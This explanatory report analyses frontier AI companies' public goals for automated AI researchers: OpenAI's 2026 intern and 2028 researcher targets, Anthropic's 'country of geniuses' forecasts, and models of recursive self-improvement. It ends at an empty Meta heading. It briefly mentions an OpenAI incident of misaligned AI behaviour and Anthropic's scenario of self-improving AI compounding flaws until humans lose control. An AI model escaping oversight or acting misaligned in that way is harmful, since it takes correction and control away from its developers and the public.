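# Frontier AI companies' public targets for automated AI researchers

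## What an automated AI researcher would do, and what counts as a target

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can carry out whole AI research projects with little human direction. No company has announced one, but several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built, have said publicly that they are working towards it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given target dates of September 2026 for a more limited "research intern" and March 2028 for the full researcher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has forecast AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Meta has founded a laboratory to build superintelligence. Investors, competitors and governments have to decide how seriously to take such statements, which is hard without knowing what the work involves, since "doing AI research" can mean anything from fixing a script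 to deciding what a company should build next.

### The six phases of AI research

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in the work and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task. Epoch AI wrote its own list because O*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help (one task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software").

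SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, is a good example because the company published its mistakes along with its results in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The model has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The project began with a decision about whether to train a model at all. Hugging Face saw few strong small models and wanted one that could run on a user's own device. This phase takes little time, but mistakes in it have serious consequences. The team thinks many training projects failed because someone chose to train a model that nobody needed.

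The team started from Llama, an architecture that Meta had already proved, and looked for changes worth making. One candidate was grouped-query attention. Attention lets a language model relate each token to the ones before it, using stored information about those earlier tokens. Grouping lets several attention units share one store, which saves memory, and the team hoped that it would not reduce quality. To find out, engineers had to write the change into the training software and assemble a dataset that balanced mathematics, code and several languages.

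The team then began training, starting with small runs. It tested every change before adopting it, because even a plausible one, such as training on a huge archive of scientific papers, can make a small model worse. *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face's post introducing the model, reports that the trial of grouped-query attention used a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data in the final run. Quality held up and memory use fell, so the team adopted the change. During the main run, training kept slowing down. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of the later chapters, reports that one cause was the data-loading software, which was building an index that grew with every step. The engineers replaced that software.

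Analysis revealed a more serious problem after a trillion tokens, when the model was performing worse than it should have. The team had split the model across many chips, and a bug had given every chip the same random seed instead of its own. Hugging Face fixed the bug and restarted the run from the beginning. When the model was done, the team shared what it had learned by publishing the model and the playbook.

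Researchers often return to building and running experiments after analysing the results, and they spend most of their time on the middle phases. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 said that hypotheses were quick to produce and implementation was slow, though they considered both crucial. That helps to explain why AI systems that write code have changed the job so much. Work at a frontier lab can also be messier than the SmolLM3 project. Epoch AI points out that it can mean coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

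### Assistant, intern, researcher

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale is a concrete reference for interpreting the vaguer job titles.

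An assistant sits around 2. On the SmolLM3 project it would have written the data-loading code when asked and perhaps explained an error message. An intern takes on a whole task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Finding out why the model is weaker than it should be after a trillion tokens is that sort of task, and AI systems already do similar ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it had isolated the one debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would normally take two to three days.

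The full researcher would also choose its own tasks. About six months before the intern was due, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an interview that the two differ in how long they can work alone and how specific their instructions have to be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to be able to work from an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment" (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend). Pachocki's own use of AI is consistent with this distinction. The Decoder reports that AI now finishes over a weekend experiments that once took Pachocki a week of coding, but that Pachocki would not let it design a whole complex system.

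For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected much the same progression, with AI first speeding up programming, then handling pieces of research, and finally running complete research cycles.

Anthropic concedes that Claude still lags well behind people in judging which problems matter and which results to trust. It also argues that this may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs like the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The SmolLM3 project partly supports this argument, since the team lost a trillion tokens of training to a seed bug and a brilliant idea would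 not have helped. But the decision to build a small model determined the purpose of all that work. The automated researcher OpenAI describes would work "under human supervision", which is closer to a 4 than a 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

### Recursive self-improvement

A system that could do all six phases could build a better version of itself, which could then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 and predicted that it would end in an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic reserves the term RSI for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term far more loosely. He includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where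 the gains soon fizzle out, and in this sense RSI is already under way.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account of how the strong version might go. Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so it also shows how people inside the companies think about the goal. It describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Even without the second step, the change would be dramatic. Once AI does research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single frontier lab's present computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the labs now employ.

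Ideas also get harder to find, which works against this. Chan and colleagues express the balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when diminishing returns push it below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

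Those conditions are far from certain, and the estimates rest on limited historical data. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the labs has the data to settle whether experiments need that much more. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however capable the researcher is.

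Ord puts this last point mathematically. A common model of the feedback loop is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the AI's capability and k and p are constants. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential. With p greater than 1, A reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real system, but modellers take it as a sign of explosive growth. Ord objects that the equation leaves out the generation time, which is the time taken to go round the loop once. If every generation needs some fixed period, A can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large each improvement is. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Even with a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than any exponential, so many alarming outcomes remain possible.

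Some doubt that the loop is close to starting. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article DeepLearning.AI published in response to Anthropic's post, stresses the distance between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire endeavour. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs were. The lab researchers see more unpublished evidence but also have a larger stake in the answer. The study obtained only 25 interviews from 182 invitations, so the split is suggestive at best.

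### Why companies want it

The most obvious motive is speed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Another motive is cost. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of salary, and OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. The companies also hope to automate safety research. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale, on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% for roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale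 models. Ord suspects that recursive self-improvement would speed up AI capabilities more than safety work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) would rather aim for AI that does research with people, which they consider safer and easier to achieve.

### The parts of a declaration

A company's public statement about automated AI researchers has four elements: the capability it names, the date, the measure of success and who applies it, and the strength of the commitment. OpenAI's statement about the research intern was most precise about the date. The capability was fairly clear, although "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI judged its own success, and announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". A goal is a stronger commitment than a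 guess but much weaker than a contract, so nobody would have had a claim against OpenAI if it had not produced an intern by October.

The automated AI researcher due by March 2028 is also a target, because OpenAI says it is building the system and intends to have it by then. Anthropic's remark that AI systems in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the current trend holds, is a forecast, because Anthropic does not commit to making it come true. The forecast does have a date and an outside measure, since the evaluation group METR tracks how long a task AI models can complete half the time.

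Reporters and readers easily confuse targets with forecasts. The Information, for example, called OpenAI's dates a "very specific prediction" when the company first gave them. The distinction matters when a date is missed, because a company can miss a target on purpose, while a failed forecast was simply wrong. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and OpenAI says that whether it proceeds must depend on its ability to preserve human control. If OpenAI has no automated researcher by March 2028, the reason could be technical failure or a decision to wait.

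Pachocki's essay also lists "a personal AGI" for everyone among OpenAI's guiding aims. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of what people can. This aim is an aspiration because it has no date or test by which anyone could show that OpenAI had missed it.

A safety threshold is a level of ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. On August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's safety rules, and OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. A company that sets a threshold promises how it will respond if a model reaches it, but does not promise to reach it by any date. The same company may also have named that ability as a target.

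## OpenAI's two dates: September 2026 and March 2028

OpenAI gave both dates in an hour-long livestream on October 28, 2025, the day it also announced a new corporate structure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the start that the structure was the news of the day, but left it until near the end so that he and Pachocki could first cover research, products and data centres. Under the new structure, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), and initially owns about 26% of it. Altman said the corporation would operate more like a normal company and could therefore attract the money for computing, to which OpenAI had already committed about $1.4 trillion. Part of that computing was for the research plan Pachocki had described.

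### The livestream

Pachocki measured progress by how long a model's tasks would take a person. In the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), he put the models of the time at about five hours, because they matched the best human contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He expected that figure to keep rising quickly, and he took the "somewhat unusual step" of making public OpenAI's plans for that rise. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted "quite capable AI research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its own researchers by using a large amount of computing. By March 2028, it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

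Both men hedged. Pachocki warned that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," without saying which ones (in 2023 OpenAI had set itself the goal of building an automated alignment researcher). He thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. That is a weak claim, since people call things plausible even when they think they probably won't happen. But Altman also described this work as the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, and Pachocki said OpenAI currently plans and organises itself around the dates, which makes them more than forecasts.

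Altman used firmer language in his written recap on X, calling the dates "internal goals". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quoted his new names for the two systems, an "automated AI research intern" and a "true automated AI researcher". He said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He also wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but was publishing the goals because the potential impacts were so large that the public had an interest in knowing.

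Altman gave another reason during the livestream, when a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki answered first, saying that people would look back on these years as a period of transition. He said OpenAI had once imagined AGI as a single point, but successes at chess, Go, conversation and mathematics had turned out to mark how many years away it was. Altman then called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

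This is a good argument, because people could in principle check whether a system completes research projects, while they can dispute indefinitely whether it is AGI. But the argument depends on OpenAI supplying a definition, which it did not do that day.

Reporters had to guess what OpenAI meant by an intern. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* described it as ChatGPT with extra functions for the general public, and The Decoder described a system for accelerating scientific research in general. Pachocki had spoken only of accelerating OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published soon afterwards, did not make the target clearer. It said that systems able to solve hard problems seemed closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what 100% would be.

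### Did the bar for the intern move?

Pachocki discussed both goals in interviews in spring 2026. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) discussed the 2028 goal again in June. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had its automated research intern. The descriptions of the goals changed as follows.

| | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, due March 2028 |
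|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a large amount of computing | Delivers larger research projects autonomously; "fully automated" |
| Spring 2026 | Carries out specific technical ideas; takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | Works alone for longer, from less specific instructions |
| June 2026 | Not mentioned | AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its researchers |
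| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment |

OpenAI mostly clarified its criterion for the intern milestone rather than changing it, but it did so late. In the spring interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, the host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know it had reached the milestone, and whether it had a specific workflow in mind. Pachocki named no test and only distinguished an intern from a full researcher. He said OpenAI was on track, citing its use of Codex, its coding agent, for most of its coding and its models' progress in research mathematics and physics.

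However, the length of the tasks was already public by then. The Decoder reported in March that Pachocki wanted to be able to give a system tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI used nearly the same words in September, so it did not invent them to fit what it had built. Tasks of that length are also a real advance, since three working days are 24 hours, almost five times the five hours that Pachocki credited to models in October 2025.

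But OpenAI did drop one demanding part of the original goal. In October 2025 the intern was supposed to make OpenAI's researchers meaningfully faster. Under the September definition, a system qualifies by what it can do, whether or not research speeds up. An agent could complete several days' work in an afternoon and leave the organisation no faster, if its researchers then had to wait for chips or spend the time saved checking the results. OpenAI does believe that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it describes this as an impression that many of its staff share and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures for code and experiments. The September definition also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

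The phrase "under human direction" could also mean anything from describing the task once and coming back for the result to stepping in every hour to correct the agent. In OpenAI's own data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used a different test. In July, when a reporter from The Information asked him about progress towards the automated intern, he said he would choose GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This is a more natural reading of the word "intern" than OpenAI's definition, which requires rather less than the name "research intern" suggests. It compares the AI with the person who normally has the job, and outsiders could imagine running the test. But human research interns usually spend months on a project, and a model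 could be better at most of the tasks involved without being able to do the whole project.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* pointed out that the announcement came only a day after the company had acknowledged another incident of misaligned AI behaviour. OpenAI also conceded in the announcement that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, a passage that Fortune (2026) highlighted. On the same day Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had announced the goal, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

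### What the 2028 researcher has to do

Unlike the intern, the researcher would choose its own tasks. In the spring interview, Pachocki said that anyone building something large with AI agents still has to supply the overall vision and recognise which pieces fit together. The 2028 system would take over much of that work.

He also explained why this is difficult to train. OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. That is easiest when the results are quick to check, as with a short mathematics problem. With a problem that takes a year, everybody may agree on what a solution would look like but have no idea how to start. The model has to learn to judge partial progress, including whether a line of work is worth continuing. Pachocki was optimistic but called this a research challenge, so meeting the March 2028 date depends on solving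 a problem that was still open when he spoke.

It is less clear how much people would still do. OpenAI's wording went from "fully automated" in October 2025 to "in tandem with our own researchers" in June 2026 and "under human supervision" in September. This is a smaller retreat than it looks, because Pachocki had already told viewers of the livestream that people would still choose which goals to pursue. Altman and Pachocki gave a reason for the change in June, writing that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

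The June wording was weaker, though. Altman and Pachocki wrote only that OpenAI "may have" a significant fraction of its research done by AI, and did not say a fraction of what. Measured by working time, OpenAI had arguably reached that point within about two months. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, or about three quarters of the total working time. Yet OpenAI did not claim to have an automated researcher, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In September it again described a system it aims to build by March 2028, and reported "strong progress" towards it. Most likely, OpenAI's technical ambition has stayed about the same and it now stresses the human role more. But it has not said whether the system must still meet Pachocki's original standard of delivering larger projects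 autonomously.

Supervision could mean approving every experiment or reading a report once a month, and only a system supervised in the second way would resemble the researcher Pachocki described in 2025. OpenAI also hasn't specified how large a project must be or how often the system must succeed. It could count only results good enough to go into its main models, or any competent piece of work. Altman argued for dated goals on the grounds that OpenAI would define what an automated AI researcher means. More than a year later, OpenAI has given a one-sentence definition of the intern but only a description of the researcher.

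### How firm the two goals are

OpenAI has kept to March 2028 for the automated researcher in every version of the goal, so that date is as firm as the intern's was, but the company has been much vaguer about what the researcher should be able to do.

The weakest part of OpenAI's targets is how it measures whether it has met them. OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the intern target, and it has named neither a test nor an outside judge for the researcher target. It does say that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that it will keep publishing figures even without such a rule. Those figures would give outsiders something to examine in 2028, though OpenAI would still choose what to measure.

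OpenAI has kept the option to delay for safety reasons. It did so in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause did not make it miss the September date, but a longer one could easily make it miss the 2028 date. OpenAI has not said how much delay it would accept before changing the target.

OpenAI has not publicly revised the 2028 date since September, but its more recent figures give an idea of how much progress remains. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported in November that agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and that OpenAI still considered people central to AI development. This is consistent with the claim about the intern, which is allowed help. For the researcher, working without help is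 the main goal, and OpenAI had about sixteen months left to get from tasks of a few hours to whole projects.

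## Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Anthropic has no public target dates comparable to OpenAI's two. Its best-known statement about future AI is the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, coined in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how AI could improve the world. Amodei used the phrase to sum up six properties that "powerful AI" would have. He prefers that term to AGI, which he finds imprecise and laden with science fiction.

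### What makes it a country

Four of the properties describe a single genius. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, such as browsing the internet, ordering materials and giving people instructions, and it does so better than the most capable people. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

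The other two properties describe many copies of the model working at once. After training a large model, the company can use the many chips that training required to run copies of it. Amodei expected the computing clusters of about 2027 to be big enough for millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The models of 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or share a project, as colleagues would. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do roughly the work of 50 million people, the population Amodei gave the country in a January 2026 essay.

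Amodei did not expect such a country to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own speed and particle physicists lack data that intelligence cannot replace. He compared this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

Amodei's "powerful AI" is a much broader idea than an automated AI researcher. A model that met his definition could almost certainly do AI research, which is largely programming, mathematics and engineering. But OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target with a system that is useless at biology.

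It is also a forecast. The 2024 essay is mostly about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and Amodei explicitly set aside the question of when it would arrive. Anthropic is trying to build such systems, but it has not promised one by any date, and it doesn't spend as if its forecasts were certain. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quoted Amodei's warning that a company that misjudges growth by a year could go bankrupt.

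### Has the date slipped?

Amodei suggested a date in the 2024 essay. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a date in a submission on the government's plans for AI (Anthropic, 2025), but worded it differently on the web page announcing the submission. Three more statements followed in 2026, in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026) on competition with China, and Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

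| Statement | Wording | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | "as early as 2026", but perhaps "much longer" | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025, web page | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026, essay | "as little as 1–2 years away", but perhaps "considerably further out" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
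| May 2026, paper | Expects "transformative AI" to have arrived in 2028 | 2028 at the latest |
| June 2026, essay | Likely if scaling laws continue for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic describes something that could happen, while on the web page from the same month it says it expects this to happen. The web page cites *Machines of Loving Grace* for its date, but in that essay, published within the previous five months, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI might come as early as 2026.

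The submission makes one firm prediction, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before January 2029. However, Anthropic had also loosened the definition. Amodei had required the AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, but now it only had to match or exceed them, and the list of properties no longer included the speed or the millions of copies. Anthropic still called it a country, although a single model as good as a Nobel Prize winner could meet that description.

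The date has slipped, at least from the web page's version, which forecast powerful AI for about now. By June 2026 Amodei was putting it six to eighteen months later. The more cautious statements haven't been proved wrong, but a forecast worded "as early as" is almost impossible to disprove. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and presented this as what he had said in 2024. Fifteen months had passed since then, so repeating the same interval moved the date later.

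In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the date went from 2026 to 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years off, and compares it to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". Comparing the two dates is a little unfair, since 2026 was the earliest year in one forecast and 2028 is the year by which Anthropic expects the technology to have arrived. But Ding is right that Anthropic owed its readers an explanation, which its summary of the 2028 paper doesn't give.

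Amodei's reasons for expecting powerful AI soon have also changed. He has always relied on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. In 2024 he discussed AI that builds better AI only in a footnote, and thought its effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. By January 2026 this effect had become one of his main arguments. He wrote that steady improvement alone would put AI ahead of people at essentially everything within a few years, and that progress would probably be faster than that because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code.

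Since June, Amodei has argued for slower AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him in September saying that a slowdown might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and that alignment research in that time could greatly reduce the danger. In January he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Anthropic's position is now roughly that powerful AI will probably arrive by mid-2028 if progress continues, and that the world would be safer if it came later.

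### AI that builds its successor

In January 2026, Amodei thought AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026, although he thought a small model might train its successor end to end within a year or two as a proof of concept.

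Clark bases his case on public benchmarks, all of which he concedes have flaws. In late 2023, the best AI system could fix about 2% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test built from real bug reports. By spring 2026, the top score was 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where an AI must reproduce a research paper's results from its code, the top score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. In PostTrainBench, a harder test, an AI agent tries to improve the performance of a small, partly trained model. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers had produced.

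These are mostly tests of engineering. Clark argues that this is enough because, as Anthropic also argues, most progress in AI is incremental. He was less sure that AI could produce original ideas, which is why he did not expect full automation in 2027. His evidence was thin. One team had used a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team thought was mildly interesting. Since May, AI systems have proved far harder theorems, which weakens his reason for expecting a later date.

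Unusually, Clark also said what it would mean if his forecast is wrong. If no AI can build its successor by the end of 2028, he thinks the current approach to AI must have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to overcome. That conclusion is too strong, because a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also cause the forecast to be missed. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, because Clark describes the milestone both as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor and as a frontier model that is able to train its successor. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company might never let an AI try it alone.

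If a country of geniuses could almost certainly build its own successor, then anyone who accepts Clark's 60% estimate should put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2028 at not much more than that. Clark was speaking for himself, but if Anthropic's view is similar, "we expect" in the May paper is closer in meaning to "more likely than not" than to "we are confident".

*When AI builds itself*, which Clark and a colleague wrote for Anthropic in June, describes three possible futures:

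- **The trend stalls.** Good research judgement may turn out not to come from more data and computing power, or the world may run short of chips and electricity. Even then, Anthropic expects big changes as existing AI spreads, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Progress would still be only as fast as its slowest part, and at Anthropic people already struggle to review code as quickly as AI produces it.
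- **AI improves itself.** This is full recursive self-improvement, and its pace depends on the supply of computing power. People mostly supervise and check. Small flaws in today's models could grow as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. It thinks the evidence points to compounding gains, and calls full self-improvement plausible. Clark was less cautious a month earlier, when he thought AI able to build its successor would probably exist by the end of 2028. The two views are compatible if compounding gains come first and lead to self-improvement, but the company did not adopt Clark's date, and its timeline of AI development gives the year for "closing the loop" as "20XX?". OpenAI's description of March 2028 is also close to compounding gains with people in charge.

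### Arguing from the forecast

Anthropic mostly uses the "country of geniuses" to argue for government action. In the March 2025 submission, it asked the White House to tighten export controls on AI chips, build up the capacity to test models for security risks, and aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It wanted the chip controls to cover the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and a lower limit on the orders that some countries could place without a licence, then 1,700 advanced chips.

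In January 2026 Amodei expanded the phrase into a thought experiment in which 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether the new country is hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator controls it, and how it will affect everyone else's jobs. Amodei thought a competent official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever", and Fortune (2026) led its report with that warning.

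In the May paper, Anthropic applied the idea to China and argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in its export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. In June Amodei imagined 100 million geniuses, including 10 million assigned to military strategy and 10 million to making drones. He thought an army three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

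He also wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers, and the government could block a model that failed. One of the four is automated research that could accelerate the other three, so Anthropic is asking for government checks on an ability it expects its own models to acquire. In 2025 it had wanted mandatory testing only if evidence of critical risks emerged.

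The case for export controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei concedes that withholding chips can delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own. That delay matters far more if powerful AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040. Amodei says he would oppose selling the chips even if powerful AI were much further off, since every sale helps China in the meantime. Ding thinks a longer timeline weakens the case for controls, because they also push China to build an independent chip industry.

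Ding's main evidence is that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to transform armies and economies. This concerns how quickly AI will spread, so Ding could be right even if Amodei is right about when powerful AI will exist. Amodei allows for a lag of a few years before society feels many of the consequences. Ding expects a lag of ten years or more, but gives little attention to the possibility that self-improving AI would spread faster than electricity did.

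### Is it marketing?

Anthropic's forecast invites suspicion because it makes the company's technology sound momentous and supports rules that would hold back some of its competitors. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* expresses that suspicion in its title. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called Anthropic's research agenda on self-improvement partly "a positioning play", because the company has built its brand on being the responsible AI lab. Ding accuses Anthropic of strategically deploying a state of emergency.

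According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. One complaint is that he exaggerates the dangers of open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. These critics have interests too; Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips whose export Amodei wants to restrict.

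Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei casts himself as the reasonable man between two extremes. Mowshowitz thinks this narrows the range of actions people will consider and punishes those who speak more plainly about the danger.

Clark told Axios that the motive has always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, he also said the company wanted to prepare lawmakers before self-improvement became a pressing issue. Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He thinks people are worried because the risks are real, and he considers it his duty to be open about them.

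His behaviour fits this up to a point. Early in 2026 a director suggested an advertising campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, and Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes were existential. But during the football World Cup that summer, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei evidently does not want to soothe the public, though a company known for caution can also advertise itself by sounding alarmed.

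The accusation about favourable rules is weak if it means that Anthropic wants to burden small companies. The transparency laws it supported in California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and its June proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models. The accusation is more convincing if it is about larger competitors. Export controls hurt Chinese developers, and a developer of open models could not comply with an order to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic would gain commercially in both cases, but it could also be right about the danger, whatever its motives.

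Anthropic's forecasts will be easier to judge. Ding's complaint about a permanent emergency applies to Amodei's "one to two years", which Amodei can renew indefinitely. It applies much less to Clark's forecast, because Clark named a year and said in advance what he would conclude if he was wrong.

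## Meta's superintelligence lab and the goals of other developers

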